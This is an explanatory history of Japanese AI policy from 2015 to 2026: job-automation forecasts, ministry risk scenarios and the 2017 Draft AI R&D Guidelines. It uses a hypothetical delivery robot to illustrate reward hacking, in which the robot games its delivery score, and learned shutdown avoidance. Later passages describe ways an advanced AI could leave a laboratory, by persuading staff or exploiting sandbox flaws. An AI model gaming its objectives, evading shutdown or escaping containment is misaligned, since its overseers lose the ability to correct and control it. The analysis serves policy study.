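In 2016 the economists Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn estimated that only 9 per cent of jobs in 21 OECD countries could be automated. In a comparison of forecasts, the Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare noted that they thought even this might be too high. Nomura had assumed that everyone in an occupation does the same work, and asked whether a computer could do all of it. Arntz and her colleagues looked instead at the tasks that individual workers perform. Many people in "high-risk" occupations spend part of their day on work that is hard for computers, such as dealing with customers, so a machine could take over some of their tasks but not the whole job.

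The JSAI ethics committee preferred this approach and cited Japan's automatic ticket gates, which ended ticket punching but did not eliminate station staff, who now do other things. In the National Diet Library's *Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence/Robotics and Work/Employment* (2018), 23 researchers likewise described the short-term effect as the "substitution of tasks" rather than the "replacement of jobs".

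Isamu Yamamoto, a labour economist at Keio University, had other criticisms of Frey and Osborne, according to the Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare's *第３回労働政策基本部会（12月5日開催）ヒアリング概要*. He said they had relied on subjective forecasts and had ignored both the price of new technology and the jobs it might create. But he still thought jobs in Japan were at risk, because Japanese companies, which rarely dismiss regular staff, had kept many routine tasks that American companies had already automated. Those tasks could disappear suddenly. He was most worried about people on temporary and part-time contracts, because companies had given them the most routine work.

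The estimates also differ because they measure different things. Nomura's 49 per cent and Arntz's 9 per cent both measure what machines could do, while METI tried to forecast employment. JILPT reports that METI estimated in 2017 that Japan would have 7.35 million fewer jobs by 2030 if it changed nothing, but only 1.61 million fewer if companies used AI well and moved people to work that needed them.

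### What workers told the ministry

MIC used the 49 per cent figure in its 2016 white paper on communications, with Nomura's caveats in a footnote. It also hired Nomura to survey workers about how they felt about AI. According to MIC's full survey report, Nomura questioned 1,106 workers in Japan and 1,105 in the United States online from 4 to 7 March 2016. AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol began two days later, so the answers do not reflect it.

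| | Japan | United States |
|---|---|---|
| AI already in use at their workplace | 5.0% | 13.7% |
| Workplace planning to introduce it | 5.6% | 16.5% |
| In favour of AI at their own workplace | 35.7% | 40.8% |
| Against it | 17.3% | 35.4% |
| Neither | 47.0% | 23.7% |
| Planning no preparation for AI | 51.2% | 22.8% |

The last row comes from the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC)'s *Overview of 2016 White Paper on Information and Communications in Japan* (2016), and the others from its *人工知能（AI）の進化が雇用等に与える影響* (2016). The survey also asked about AI as a boss, colleague or subordinate. Japanese workers objected less than Americans overall, and they disliked an AI boss most. MIC saw this low resistance as an advantage for the spread of AI.

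Japanese workers seem to have been more indifferent to AI than enthusiastic about it. They were less likely than American workers to oppose AI, but also slightly less likely to favour it, and half of them planned to do nothing about it. MIC itself suggested that AI did not yet seem real to them. The samples also did not represent the two workforces. Nomura drew half of each sample from four groups of jobs that it considered easy to automate and half from four that it considered hard to automate. About three-quarters of the Japanese respondents were men, compared with fewer than half of the American respondents.

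MIC also consulted experts, and 23 of the 27 who replied expected AI to make up for the shrinking supply of labour. Only four of the 27 specialised in AI. The Diet Library's researchers later found the same emphasis in Japanese policy as a whole, with Japan discussing AI as a remedy for ageing while the United States and Europe worried more about inequality.

### The debaters as advisers

Matsuo had the most influence on the government. MIC's survey report took much of its history of AI from his popular book, and Nomura interviewed him for the report. The Cabinet Office's Advisory Board received his committee's paper on ethics at its fourth meeting, and Arisa Ema, who co-wrote the paper, was a member of the board. Since 2023 Matsuo has chaired the government's AI Strategy Council.

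The survey report also contained a very similar argument: AI has no will of its own, and nobody expected it to start finding its own goals in the near future, so humans had to choose suitable goals for it. This view supports rules for developers and users but gives little reason to prepare for a machine that resists control, such as the runaway network on the MIC panel's list of risks.

Yamamoto and Ueda of Nomura spoke to a labour ministry panel on 5 December 2017, and the Advisory Board also considered work in its report. Inoue, whose forecast was the most extreme, presented slides to MIC in 2026, ten years after his book came out.

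### The forecasts in 2025 and 2026

The first ten years of Nomura's ten-to-twenty-year period ended in December 2025. The government's labour force survey counted an average of about 68 million people in work in 2025, up from about 64 million in 2015, when the study came out, mainly because more women and older people had taken jobs. Unemployment fell from 3.4 to about 2.5 per cent over the same period. For METI's pessimistic forecast to come true, Japan would have to lose more than ten million jobs by 2030.

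These figures count against the popular belief that half of all jobs would soon disappear. They do not refute Nomura, which had estimated only what machines could do, or Inoue, who expected AGI in about 2030. In *How will artificial general intelligence change the economy?* (2025), Inoue still forecast possible mass unemployment, with AGI replacing office workers and general-purpose robots replacing manual workers.

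Nomura's ranking of occupations looks less accurate than its total. Its low-risk list included graphic designers, copywriters and freelance writers, because the researchers thought creative work was hard to automate. In his 2026 slides, Inoue names writers and designers among the first groups that generative AI affects. Bus and taxi drivers were on the high-risk list, but Japan still has too few of them.

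Direct evidence on AI and Japanese jobs remains thin. One of the two main economy-wide studies in *AI and Employment*, RIETI's review of recent research, came from Denmark, where Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found almost no effect of generative AI on pay or working hours. The Cabinet Office's research institute simulated the effect on Japanese wages in *The Effect of AI on Wages in Japan Using Computable General Equilibrium*, but the results depend on assumptions about which jobs AI can do. Inoue reports that Japanese companies are hiring fewer middle-aged programmers. He gives no figures, and the fall may have other causes, but his theory suggests that programming is the first place to look for an effect.

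## What MIC's experts thought could go wrong: the scenarios of 2016 and 2017

While popular authors argued about jobs and the year 2045, MIC's panels worked out in more detail how AI might do harm. The 2016 panel wrote risk scenarios for Report 2016, and in 2017 a committee of the Conference assessed benefits and risks together.

The panel was fairly calm about the future. In its introduction, it mentioned fears that AI would outwit people, take their jobs and rule them, and replied that human beings still design AI systems and make the rules. In a footnote to the full text, however, MIC repeated the 2015 study group's conclusion that AI could surpass human beings sometime after 2045.

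### How the panel built its scenarios

Experts often estimate a risk from past events. The panel thought this would be hard for AI networks, because new dangers would appear faster than people could gain experience with them. It therefore imagined specific situations and asked what people should do in each. According to the overview of the report by 総務省 (MIC), the panel limited this first attempt to robots, because it expected their use to grow quickly. It used the word broadly, to include self-driving cars and robot pets.

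For each scenario the panel answered the same questions:

1. When might it happen? The answer was one of the four stages of AI networking, or a decade.
2. How likely is it, from low to high?
3. How much damage would it do, from small to large?
4. What further risks could it set off?
5. What should people assess, how should they manage the risk, and what should they tell the public?

The panel could also answer "uncertain". The overview doesn't define "low" or "large" numerically and cites no data for the individual ratings, so the ratings are best read as the experts' opinions.

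The panel sorted its scenarios into ten kinds of risk. The first four in the table are functional risks, in which an AI network fails to work as it should. The other six concern the law and people's rights, although an accident can belong to both groups.

| Kind of risk | Scenario | Stage | Likelihood | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | Hackers take over a robot | 1 | High | Medium |
| Security | Hackers attack the cloud service behind the robots | 2 | High | Large |
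| Communication networks | A delay or outage makes a robot stop or misbehave | 1 | High | Medium |
| Communication networks | Unplanned links between systems make a robot misbehave | 2 | Low | Large |
| Opacity | A poor interface hides why a robot acted | 1 | High | Small |
| Opacity | Many linked AIs steer a robot and nobody can trace why it acted | 2 | Medium | Large |
| Loss of control | Attackers hijack a robot's built-in software | 1 | Low | Large |
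| Loss of control | A driver cannot take over from a self-driving car | 1 (2020s) | Medium | Medium |
| Accidents | A driver lets go of the wheel and cannot react in an emergency | 1 | Medium | Medium |
| Accidents | Self-driving cars share false information and traffic seizes up | 2 | Low | Large |
| Crime | Fraudsters send a friendly-looking robot to collect the money | 1 | Medium | Medium |
| Crime | A criminal controls another person through AI linked to the brain | 3 | Uncertain | Medium |
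| Consumers' rights | An owner fails to update a robot dog, and a virus helps burglars | 1 | High | Medium |
| Consumers' rights | A firm goes bankrupt, its robot dog stops singing, and the elderly owner falls ill | 2 | Medium | Medium |
| Privacy | A service robot spreads a false or discriminatory health profile | 1 | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| Privacy | A drone delivers unwanted goods because of a chat with a robot | 2 | Medium | Medium |
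| Human dignity and individual autonomy | A robot steers its user's decisions by controlling information | 2 | Medium | Large |
| Human dignity and individual autonomy | A robot re-creates a dead person | 3 | Low | Uncertain |
| Democracy and government | Foreigners "enter" Japan through remote-controlled robots, without border checks | 1 | Low | Uncertain |
| Democracy and government | Abandoned robots demand the vote | 4 | Low | Large |

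Half of the scenarios belong to stage 1, when each AI system still works alone, and only one belongs to stage 4. Five of the seven scenarios with large damage belong to stage 2, when AI systems begin to work together. This fits MIC's view that connections between systems were the main source of danger. The attack on the cloud service was the only scenario the panel rated both highly likely and very damaging.

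### The driver who cannot take over

The near-term case of lost control concerns a "Level 3" car, which drives itself but needs a person to take over when it cannot cope. This is the only scenario that the panel assigned to a decade, the 2020s. The car malfunctions on the road, and the driver tries to intervene but cannot, because of a mechanical fault or because years of letting the car drive have weakened the driver's skills. Besides the loss of control, the panel listed an accident and the loss of transport as risks. It wanted the danger to the driver assessed, along with the effects on nearby vehicles and the traffic system.

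The countermeasures it proposed were tests and courses to keep drivers in practice, continued monitoring, public education for drivers and better sharing of information in emergencies. These would help drivers who are out of practice but do little for a driver locked out by a fault, who needs a car that can stop safely without help. The scenario is still useful because it starts from an ordinary human weakness and researchers could check it, for instance by measuring in a driving simulator how well people take over after long periods without steering.

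### The stray robots

Machines turn against people by their own choice in only one scenario, set in stage 4, when human beings and AI networks coexist. In it, people throw away robots they no longer want, which the panel called 野良ロボット (*nora robotto*), "stray robots", after stray dogs. The robots band together and demand the vote and other rights. The panel rated this as unlikely but very damaging, and listed loss of control as a further risk.

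It called for experts to assess whether robots could ever be intelligent enough to make such a demand and, if so, whether they would. It suggested registering robots so that none become strays, and restricting in advance the development of AI that might rebel against humanity. People would also need to discuss how humans and robots should relate to each other.

Restricting development is a strong measure for a ministry panel that wanted to promote AI. The panel considered a ban on building something in only one other scenario, the robot that re-creates the dead. The overview does not explain how anyone would recognise an AI that might rebel, or who would enforce the limit. It is easier to see how registration would work, but it deals with abandonment, not with the machines' intelligence or aims.

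This scenario attracted attention out of proportion to its place in the report. Four days after the report was published, Whalen (2016) opened *Rogue Robots*, an article for Anime News Network, by asking whether robots could demand the vote, become criminals or revolt. In the panel's two crime scenarios, however, the criminals are people who misuse robots or AI.

### Loss of control

The panel described two scenarios for loss of control. In one, the driver cannot intervene. In the other, human attackers hijack a robot's firmware, the built-in software that operates it, or install a false update. Neither scenario involves a runaway AI network. For the hijacked robot, the panel proposed disconnecting it from the network, stopping or restarting it, and then repairing it. This assumes that the robot can still be stopped after an attacker has rewritten its software, which would probably require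 a separate physical switch.

In April the panel had placed the danger of losing control at stage 4, but the exercise led it to conclude by June that small, local losses of control could happen well before then and needed prompt attention. It also concluded that one robot's failure could spread through the network to others, so people would have to protect the whole system as well as each machine. The panel could reach these conclusions without statistics, by thinking through how the machines connect and who is supposed to stop them.

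The superintelligence on the panel's April list of dangers did not get a scenario at all. The report did cover some of the same ground in its advice on controllability, one of the eight principles it proposed for developers. Slides from autumn 2016 by 総務省 reproduce this advice. The panel wanted developers to assess the risk that an AI would change itself and cause a network to malfunction. It suggested studying two ways to control an AI:

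- People could limit its capabilities, for example by restricting its access to the outside world and to networks, or by building in an emergency stop.
- They could shape its motives through rules, goals and the reward function, which is the score that a learning system tries to maximise.

The panel also asked who should hold the right of control in a network of many AIs, and what should happen when a broken connection cuts an AI off from its controllers. It left both questions to later research.

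### Opacity, dignity and democracy

The panel expected opacity to be a minor problem at first and to become serious as more systems were connected. It thought poor interfaces would often obscure why a robot acted as it did, but with little damage. Once many AIs jointly controlled a robot, its behaviour could become a black box. The panel said both cases could lead to loss of control and accidents. It proposed keeping logs for later checks, tracing causes, and repeating tests of how the systems work together. Logs can show which system sent a command, but they may not explain why a neural network produced it.

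On human dignity, the panel was most concerned about manipulation. A robot that selects what its user reads and hears could shape how that person makes decisions, which the panel also saw as a danger to democracy. It proposed close attention to how AI affects people's judgement, better public understanding, and design-stage indicators, but did not say what the indicators should measure. It treated the harm from the robot that re-creates a dead person as uncertain because any assessment depends on values.

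The full text also says, outside the risk table, that people's ideas of happiness may grow more alike if they connect closely through AI networks. The panel asked how this would fit with a society in which individuals pursue happiness in their own way and take responsibility for it.

The panel's two scenarios on democracy, about border control and robots demanding rights, are an odd choice. In the autumn slides, officials gave more likely examples: AI could have a bad influence on how citizens vote, and a state that used AI to govern could make decisions that nobody could follow or take responsibility for. Of these dangers, the panel's scenarios include only influence on citizens, as a side effect of the manipulative robot.

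### What scenarios can show without data

A scenario can reveal a mechanism, a chain of consequences or a missing safeguard, but not how often something will happen. The panel described its scenarios as trial examples that did not cover every risk, and asked people from each field to add to them and revise the ratings as AI developed.

The damage scale is a more serious weakness because it has no grade above "large" for irreversible harm. "Large" covers a hacked cloud service, a traffic jam across a whole system and a revolt of intelligent machines. People can repair a cloud service, but they may never regain control of AI once they lose it. The panel also did not combine likelihood and damage into a ranking, so a reader cannot tell which danger it would have tackled first.

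In practice, the panel put off the gravest dangers. It placed the revolt in the last stage and rated it unlikely, and it wrote no scenario for the runaway network or the superintelligence. There were good reasons to start with nearer problems, since the panel had less than five months for all its work and engineers could act on a faulty car straight away. But the panel had justified using scenarios by the need to prepare for risks that nobody could calculate, and that reason applies most strongly to the dangers it left out.

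### The 2017 assessments

The Conference gave the next round of work to its Committee on Impact and Risk Assessment. Hideaki Shiroyama of the University of Tokyo chaired the 34-member committee. Its members included Tomohiro Inoue, Hiroshi Yamakawa, Koichi Takahashi and Isamu Yamamoto, all participants in the public debate about AI. Unlike the 2016 panel, the committee also had executives from NEC, IBM Japan, Microsoft Japan, Google and Fujitsu's research arm.

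An MIC secretariat paper of 15 December 2016 divided the work into an "advance assessment", which was to inform the guidelines for developers by the summer of 2017, and a longer study of each sector from the user's point of view. Both relied on use cases, concrete examples of what people might do with AI. For the advance assessment, these were to come from the Cabinet Office's Advisory Board, an industry group, committee members and officials.

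The Conference (ＡＩネットワーク社会推進会議) described the results in a draft of its annual report, *報告書2017（案）* (2017). The advance assessment covered ten use cases: disaster response, vehicles, health, education, retail and logistics, manufacturing and maintenance, farming, lending, public infrastructure and daily life. The sector study was to cover twelve areas of public, personal and business life, but the committee had assessed only three by then. Officials had hoped to cover six to eight fields from an earlier list of sixteen in the first year.

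The committee looked at "impact", by which it mainly meant benefits, alongside risk. It found that AI systems would bring greater benefits when they worked together, because they could then improve a whole operation in real time. It also found that many risks recurred from one use case to another. The Conference drew up a list of eleven issues to watch, several of them more practical than the scenarios of 2016:

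- AI systems with competing or conflicting goals would have to negotiate with each other.
- Rival companies' pricing systems might coordinate their prices and so weaken competition.
- A public body or company that could not explain its AI's decisions might fail to answer a request for information or satisfy an inspector.
- Someone would have to decide how far to trust AI with important decisions, such as a medical diagnosis or whom to hire.

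### The findings on employment

In 2016 the panel expected AI to become technically able to replace even intellectual work. The panel thought people would keep jobs that needed creativity, management or hospitality. It also expected companies to pass much of their work to self-employed people, and called for a fundamental review of labour laws built around permanent staff.

The Conference was more cautious in 2017. It reported a warning that AI could cause mass unemployment because AI would also affect services and transport, which had previously taken in workers displaced by information technology. It advised readers not to rely too much on this warning, which rested on subjective forecasts and left out jobs that AI might create. But the Conference's own scenarios were also subjective forecasts, and it gave no figures for the new and better jobs it thought might appear.

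It did take seriously the argument, also made by Yamamoto, that routine work left Japan vulnerable, especially its temporary and part-time workers. It recommended education and training to help workers move into new jobs quickly. It listed continued monitoring of the labour market and ways to redistribute income as topics for later study.

### Control in the 2017 report

In the summary of its main text, the Conference toward AI Network Society (ＡＩネットワーク社会推進会議) named opacity and loss of control as the leading worries about AI networking. Its eleven issues to watch include black-box decisions but not loss of control. The Conference dealt with loss of control under future research, where it called for technology that would let AI systems supervise other AI systems and stop them if necessary. Such a supervisor could react faster than a person and watch more machines at once, but it could also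 share the flaws of the systems it supervised, particularly if developers had trained both in the same way.

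## The 2017 Draft R&D Guidelines for AI developers

The Conference advised developers on these risks in the Draft AI R&D Guidelines. It released them on 28 July 2017 as part of its annual report, according to the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Release of the Report 2017 of the Conference toward AI Network Society* (2017). A 37-person committee did most of the drafting. Susumu Hirano, a dean at Chuo University, chaired it. Its members included Yutaka Matsuo, Koichi Takahashi and Hiroshi Yamakawa, several practising lawyers, and staff of NEC, Hitachi, IBM Japan, Microsoft Japan and Google.

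Each of the nine principles in the guidelines is a single sentence, followed by a comment that explains what developers should do. Japan called the text a draft because it was meant as a starting point for talks in the G7 and the OECD. The draft still counted as guidance in Japan in April 2024, when MIC and METI merged it with two later sets of guidelines, according to 総務省・経済産業省's *AI事業者ガイドライン（第1.0版）概要* (2024).

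### The five basic philosophies

The Conference toward AI Network Society began with five "basic philosophies":

1. Everyone should benefit from living in harmony with AI networks, in a human-centred society that respects human dignity and individual autonomy.
2. Governments, developers, users and others should share the guidelines and examples of good practice across borders, as non-binding soft law.
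3. Benefits and risks should be in balance. Open research and fair competition should increase the benefits, and measures against the risks should respect academic freedom and freedom of expression.
4. The guidelines should not hinder research that uses a particular technique, or place excessive burdens on developers.
5. The people concerned should keep reviewing the guidelines and revise them as the technology advances.

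Only the first describes the society that the Conference wanted. The others mostly limit what the guidelines may demand.

The third philosophy also has a practical use, because the principles can conflict. For example, the cameras that help a robot avoid pedestrians also film them. In an issues paper of 13 December 2016, the secretariat at 総務省 (MIC) suggested that a philosophy of balance could guide developers in such cases, so the guidelines might not need to rank the principles. The final text does not rank them, so developers can adapt to each case, but an outsider will find it hard to show that a developer struck the wrong balance.

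### What counts as AI

The Conference defined AI software as software that can change its own outputs or programs during use, by learning from data, information or knowledge, or by other methods. An AI system is any system that contains AI software, such as a robot or a cloud service.

A delivery robot that learns faster ways to deliver parcels as it works is an AI system, but one that follows a fixed route under fixed rules is not, however advanced its engineering.

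A late draft of the annual report by the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (総務省) gives the reason for this definition. A system that changes through learning may create risks that its developer can hardly foresee or prevent, so it needs more care than older information technology. The comments on safety, security, privacy and user assistance all remind developers of this possibility.

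Read strictly, the definition would exclude a neural network that stops learning before release. A footnote probably covers such a network, because it lists inference from data among the "other methods" by which software may change its outputs. But much ordinary software also infers from data, so the boundary is less clear than it first appears.

The principles apply to whole systems, not just their software. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications gave this answer to a commenter in the first public consultation who had argued that software alone could not ensure controllability or safety. This is sensible, since a robot's ability to brake, for example, depends on more than its learning program.

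A developer is anyone who conducts research and development on AI systems, including a company that offers a network service based on its own AI. Users include both the final customer and a company that offers a service based on someone else's AI. One company can be both. For example, a robot company that buys image-recognition software and combines it with its own navigation program is a user in relation to the supplier and a developer in relation to its customers.

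The guidelines cover only AI systems that can connect to a network, because the benefits and risks of these systems can cross borders immediately. This excludes very few systems, as MIC's experts had noted in 2016 that most AI could technically connect to a network. The guidelines also exclude development in closed spaces, such as laboratories, which is a more important limit.

### The footnote on general AI

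The definition describes software by what it does and sets no upper limit on its intelligence, so it could later cover AGI as well as the narrow AI the Conference mainly had in mind.

The English footnote on this point is brief. In a Japanese draft of the guidelines, 総務省 gave seven reasons for leaving room for AGI:

- Leaving out one kind of AI would break the promise not to favour particular techniques.
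- AI was developing quickly and in uncertain directions.
- Experts disagreed about when AGI would arrive.
- Many thought that narrow and general AI formed a continuum, which would make it hard to draw a line between them.
- People feared that autonomous AI and AGI would bring wider risks than narrow AI, and developers could not win the public's trust without responding to that fear.
- The guidelines would not be binding.
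- Other bodies in Japan and abroad were also considering AGI.

The draft annual report cited a 2016 White House report to illustrate the disagreement among experts. The White House report described a consensus among private-sector experts that AGI was at least decades away, but also noted that half of AI researchers put the chance of human-level AI by 2040 at 50 per cent or more. The Whole Brain Architecture Initiative, which Yamakawa chaired, expected AGI within ten to twenty years. A minority of the Conference's members wanted to leave AGI out for the time being.

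The majority had the better argument, since a definition that named only the techniques of 2017 would soon have been out of date. But the Conference did little with the broader definition. If AGI might bring wider risks, its developers should presumably take stronger precautions, yet none of the nine principles becomes stricter as systems grow more capable.

### The nine principles

The Conference sorted the principles into three groups. Collaboration mainly concerns the benefits of AI networking. Transparency, controllability, safety, security, privacy and ethics concern its risks. User assistance and accountability are meant to help people accept AI.

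1. Collaboration: developers should make sure that their systems can connect to and work with others. They should share the necessary information, follow international standards, support common data formats and open interfaces, and license essential patents fairly. They should also watch for unintended events when systems connect.
2. Transparency: developers should pay attention to whether people can check a system's inputs and outputs, and whether anyone can explain its judgements. This applies to systems that might affect someone's life, body, freedom, privacy or property. A footnote adds that developers need not disclose algorithms, source code or training data.
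3. Controllability: developers should assess in advance whether they can control a system, and pay attention to whether supervision and measures such as shutdown will work.
4. Safety: developers should take care that a system does no harm to life, body or property through actuators or other devices. They can reduce the danger itself, for example by giving a robot less kinetic energy, or add protection such as automatic brakes. If a robot will have to choose whom or what to protect in an accident, developers should explain the intention behind its design.
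5. Security: developers should protect information from theft, tampering and loss of access. Where necessary, they should also consider whether outsiders could take over the system and whether it can withstand physical attacks and accidents.
6. Privacy: developers should assess the effects on privacy beforehand and build in protection. Privacy here covers the peace of a person's private life, personal data and the secrecy of communications.
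7. Ethics: developers should respect human dignity and individual autonomy, particularly if a system links with the human brain or body. They should try to prevent unfair discrimination that results from prejudice in the training data, and take account of international human rights and humanitarian law.
8. User assistance: developers should provide clear interfaces, timely information and real opportunities to choose, for instance through sensible default settings and emergency warnings. They should make systems easier to use for socially vulnerable people.
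9. Accountability: developers should tell users and others about the technical characteristics of their systems, listen to their views, and cooperate with companies that use the systems to provide services.

The wording is mild even for soft law. Developers should "pay attention to" four of the principles, "take into consideration" three others, and "make efforts" to be accountable. The ethics principle is the only one under which they should simply "respect" something. The comments mostly "encourage" or "recommend" particular steps.

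Such advice can still work if customers ask about it or standards bodies turn it into tests. The Conference hoped for similar uptake and, in an attachment, asked standards bodies to publish recommended models that conform to the guidelines. There is little evidence of the results. The OECD policy database's entry *AI R&D Guidelines*, last updated in May 2023, lists no evaluation.

The safety principle is narrower than its name suggests, because it concerns harm through actuators or other devices. It applies more clearly to a robot that runs someone over than to a program that gives dangerous medical advice. Controllability is the more relevant principle when a software-only system behaves in ways its developer did not intend.

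### Controllability before and during use

In the first of its two paragraphs, the comment on controllability recommends that developers try to verify and validate a system before people use it in society. According to a footnote, verification generally means confirming formal consistency, whereas validation means confirming "substantial validity". In other words, verification checks whether a system meets its specification, and validation checks whether a system that meets its specification does what people need.

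The Conference cited *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) for this distinction. The document came from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that entrepreneurs and researchers founded in 2014. Jaan Tallinn, one of the institute's founders, had spoken at MIC's international forum in March 2017. The Conference took only the two terms from the document, but the citation connected its advice to a research programme on keeping advanced AI safe.

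The comment suggests experiments in a closed space, such as a laboratory or a secure "sandbox". Satoshi Kurihara, a member of the drafting committee, had called for such tests and used the phrase "AI ranch" (AI牧場).

Under the second paragraph, which deals with continuing control, developers should pay attention to whether supervision and countermeasures "by humans or other trustworthy AI systems" are effective. Kurihara thought having machines check machines might be the breakthrough in controllability. Koichi Hori, the committee's technical adviser, thought a large network might need AI whose purpose was to control other AI.

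The Conference did not define "trustworthy". If a developer has to check the supervising AI with another AI, that other AI needs checking too, so people eventually have to test a supervisor themselves. The word "or" also allows a system with no human supervisor, although the first basic philosophy calls for a human-centred society.

Another phrase may weaken the advice more, since it asks developers to pay attention to whether supervision is effective "to the extent possible in light of the characteristics of the technologies". This is fair to a developer whose technique cannot offer every form of control, but it also means the Conference expects less of developers whose technologies are harder to control. The comment does not advise developers to wait until they can control a system before deploying it.

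### A delivery robot that games its score

A footnote to the first paragraph gives two examples of risks to assess. A system may change through learning and begin to behave in ways its developer did not intend. It may also engage in reward hacking, formally achieving its goal but defeating the developer's intention. For reward hacking, the Conference cited *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a paper by Dario Amodei and five co-authors.

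Takahashi had raised reward hacking at the committee's first meeting, by which he meant an AI manipulating its own reward function. The footnote also covers a system that finds a shortcut to a high score without changing the function.

The delivery company could easily run into this problem. It wants customers to receive their parcels in good condition, but a robot needs a measurable goal, so the company gives it one point for each parcel logged as delivered. The log counts a delivery when a parcel leaves the robot's compartment within five metres of the right address.

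At first the robot waits at the door and hands each parcel to the customer. It then learns that it can drop the parcel at the gate and drive on. Suppose that each trip takes eight minutes, a handover four minutes and a drop one minute, and that rain and thieves claim a third of the dropped parcels. The results for an eight-hour day are:

| | Handing over at the door | Dropping at the gate |
|---|---|---|
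| Minutes per parcel | 12 | 9 |
| Parcels logged as delivered | 40 | 53 |
| Parcels that customers receive intact | 40 | about 35 |

The robot's score rises by about a third while its service gets worse. It has improved the number the company gave it, without breaking down or needing any intent to cheat.

Verification would not catch the fault, because the log and the score work exactly as the company specified. Validation could catch it if someone asked whether an empty compartment means a satisfied customer. A sandbox test might also miss it, because the laboratory has no rain or parcel theft and a colleague is always waiting at the door. The robot may also discover the shortcut only after months on real streets, so testing before release is not enough for a system that continues to learn.

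The network makes the problem worse. If the robots share what they learn, one robot's shortcut may quickly spread to the whole fleet. An online shop's payment system may accept a false "delivered" message and charge customers for parcels they never received. The comment on collaboration warns of unintended events of this kind.

Supervision helps only if the supervisor has evidence other than the robot's own log. A manager who watches the score will think the company is having its best week, and an AI supervisor that reads the same log will make the same mistake faster. The company needs an independent check, such as complaints or a code that the customer enters on receiving the parcel.

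Once the company notices the problem, it can use the three countermeasures in the comment, but each needs preparation:

- Shutdown stops the robot at once, which could be dangerous in the middle of a road. Yoichiro Itakura, a lawyer on the committee, had warned that an emergency stop could itself cause accidents, and wanted a procedure for handing control to a human.
- Disconnection keeps the shortcut from spreading to other robots. It may also cut the line over which a supervisor would send further orders, so the robot must be able to stop safely by itself.
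- Repair means changing the goal, for example by counting a parcel only after the customer has entered a code. The company then has to test again, because the robot may find a different shortcut.

A system may also learn to avoid shutdown. A stopped robot delivers no parcels, so if supervisors usually stop robots on the same few streets, a robot that learns from its score may begin to avoid those streets, even without understanding what a supervisor is. The secretariat's issues paper of December 2016 cited research by Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong in its discussion of supervision and shutdown, and cited Orseau's work again on emergency stops. In the published comment, the Conference says developers should pay attention to whether shutdown is effective, but does not mention that a system could learn to make it less effective.

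A company that carefully followed the comment's two paragraphs would test its robot's goal as well as its software, monitor the robot in use and keep a way to stop it. But the comment mentions reward hacking only in a footnote and does not explain how to look for it, so a developer unfamiliar with the problem would have to read the research paper.

### What the laboratory exemption leaves out

The guidelines apply once developers connect an AI system to a network. They do not cover development in closed spaces, such as laboratories or sufficiently secure sandboxes. The Conference toward AI Network Society justified this exemption by citing academic freedom and the size of the effect on society. Because the scope depends on connection rather than sale, the guidelines cover an unfinished system that already has internet access.

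The issues paper from the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications explains the reasoning. It describes a closed space as one in which safeguards prevent the system and the outside world from affecting each other. An AI inside such a space poses a relatively low risk to people outside, so the secretariat wanted to leave researchers as free as possible.

This was a reasonable view of most AI in 2017. An image classifier on an isolated computer could hardly hurt anyone. The exemption also helps safety research, because developers need somewhere to provoke and study dangerous behaviour. If every experiment had to meet all nine principles, some of the tests in the comment on controllability would be harder to run.

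The argument, however, depends on the laboratory actually being closed. The Conference did not define "sufficiently" secure or say who should judge it, so in practice the developer decides. The principles on security and controllability would help with that judgement, but they do not apply until the system leaves the closed space.

An AI system or its effects can also get out of a laboratory that is closed to networks. An employee can copy a dangerous program and carry it out of the building. Researchers may use a system's output, such as computer code or the design of another AI, in products outside. The system may also persuade someone to give it access, or find a flaw in the sandbox. Such abilities matter little in a delivery robot but a great deal in the advanced AI that the footnote on AGI allows for. A developer would probably first build an AGI in a laboratory, where the principles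 would not apply to it even though it would fit the definition.

Some hazards also begin in the laboratory and cause harm later. The delivery company chose its flawed scoring rule at the design stage, before any robot went online. By the time the guidelines applied, the first robots might already have learned to pursue the wrong goal. The controllability comment reduces this problem by recommending assessment before practical use. The secretariat went further in the issues paper and proposed reminding developers to prepare for all the principles while a system was still in the laboratory. The final text lacks that reminder, which would have required little extra work from researchers and left them free to experiment.

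## How the 2017 draft was softened, and who objected

Several demands, including the reminder to laboratories, disappeared between December 2016 and July 2017. In June 2016, MIC's experts wanted developers to guarantee certain results, such as that people could control the system. By July 2017, they asked developers only to keep those results in mind. The Conference also left out three ideas for rewarding developers who followed the principles.

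### The eight principles of 2016

The eight principles that Sanae Takaichi took to Takamatsu came from the interim report of MIC's 2016 panel. The panel restated them in Report 2016 that June, and 総務省 (MIC) reproduced the list in the secretariat's issues paper of 13 December 2016:

1. Transparency: ensure that people can verify and explain how AI network systems operate.
2. User assistance: take care that the systems support users and give them suitable opportunities to choose.
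3. Controllability: ensure that humans can control the systems.
4. Security: ensure that the systems are robust and reliable.
5. Safety: take care that the systems do not endanger the life or body of users and third parties.
6. Privacy: take care that the systems do not violate the privacy of users and third parties.
7. Ethics: respect human dignity and individual autonomy in research and development.
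8. Accountability: fulfil the developer's accountability to users and other stakeholders.

The panel meant the list as a minimum and expected others to add or merge principles. It also attached more detailed tasks. Under transparency, for example, it wanted developers to avoid black-box algorithms and give AI some ability to explain itself.

### From "ensure" to "pay attention to"

| Version | Controllability | Transparency |
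|---|---|---|
| Report 2016, June 2016 | Ensure that humans can control AI network systems | Ensure that people can verify and explain how the systems operate |
| Issues paper, December 2016 | Ensure controllability. Test AI in isolation before public use if loss of control is likely or the likelihood is uncertain. Ensure effective supervision and countermeasures by humans or other trustworthy AI | If important rights or decisions are at stake, ensure that people can check inputs, outputs and communications. Try to make judgements checkable and operation explainable, as far as is technically and economically feasible |
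| Draft R&D Guidelines, July 2017 | Pay attention to controllability | Pay attention to whether people can check inputs and outputs and whether anyone can explain the results of judgements |

The Conference weakened the verb in four of the eight principles. In 2016 developers had to "ensure" transparency, controllability and security, and to "fulfil" their accountability. In 2017 they had to "pay attention to" the first three and "make efforts" to be accountable. The verbs for safety, privacy, ethics and user assistance stayed much the same. The four weakened principles were the ones under which an outsider could most easily have shown that a developer had failed.

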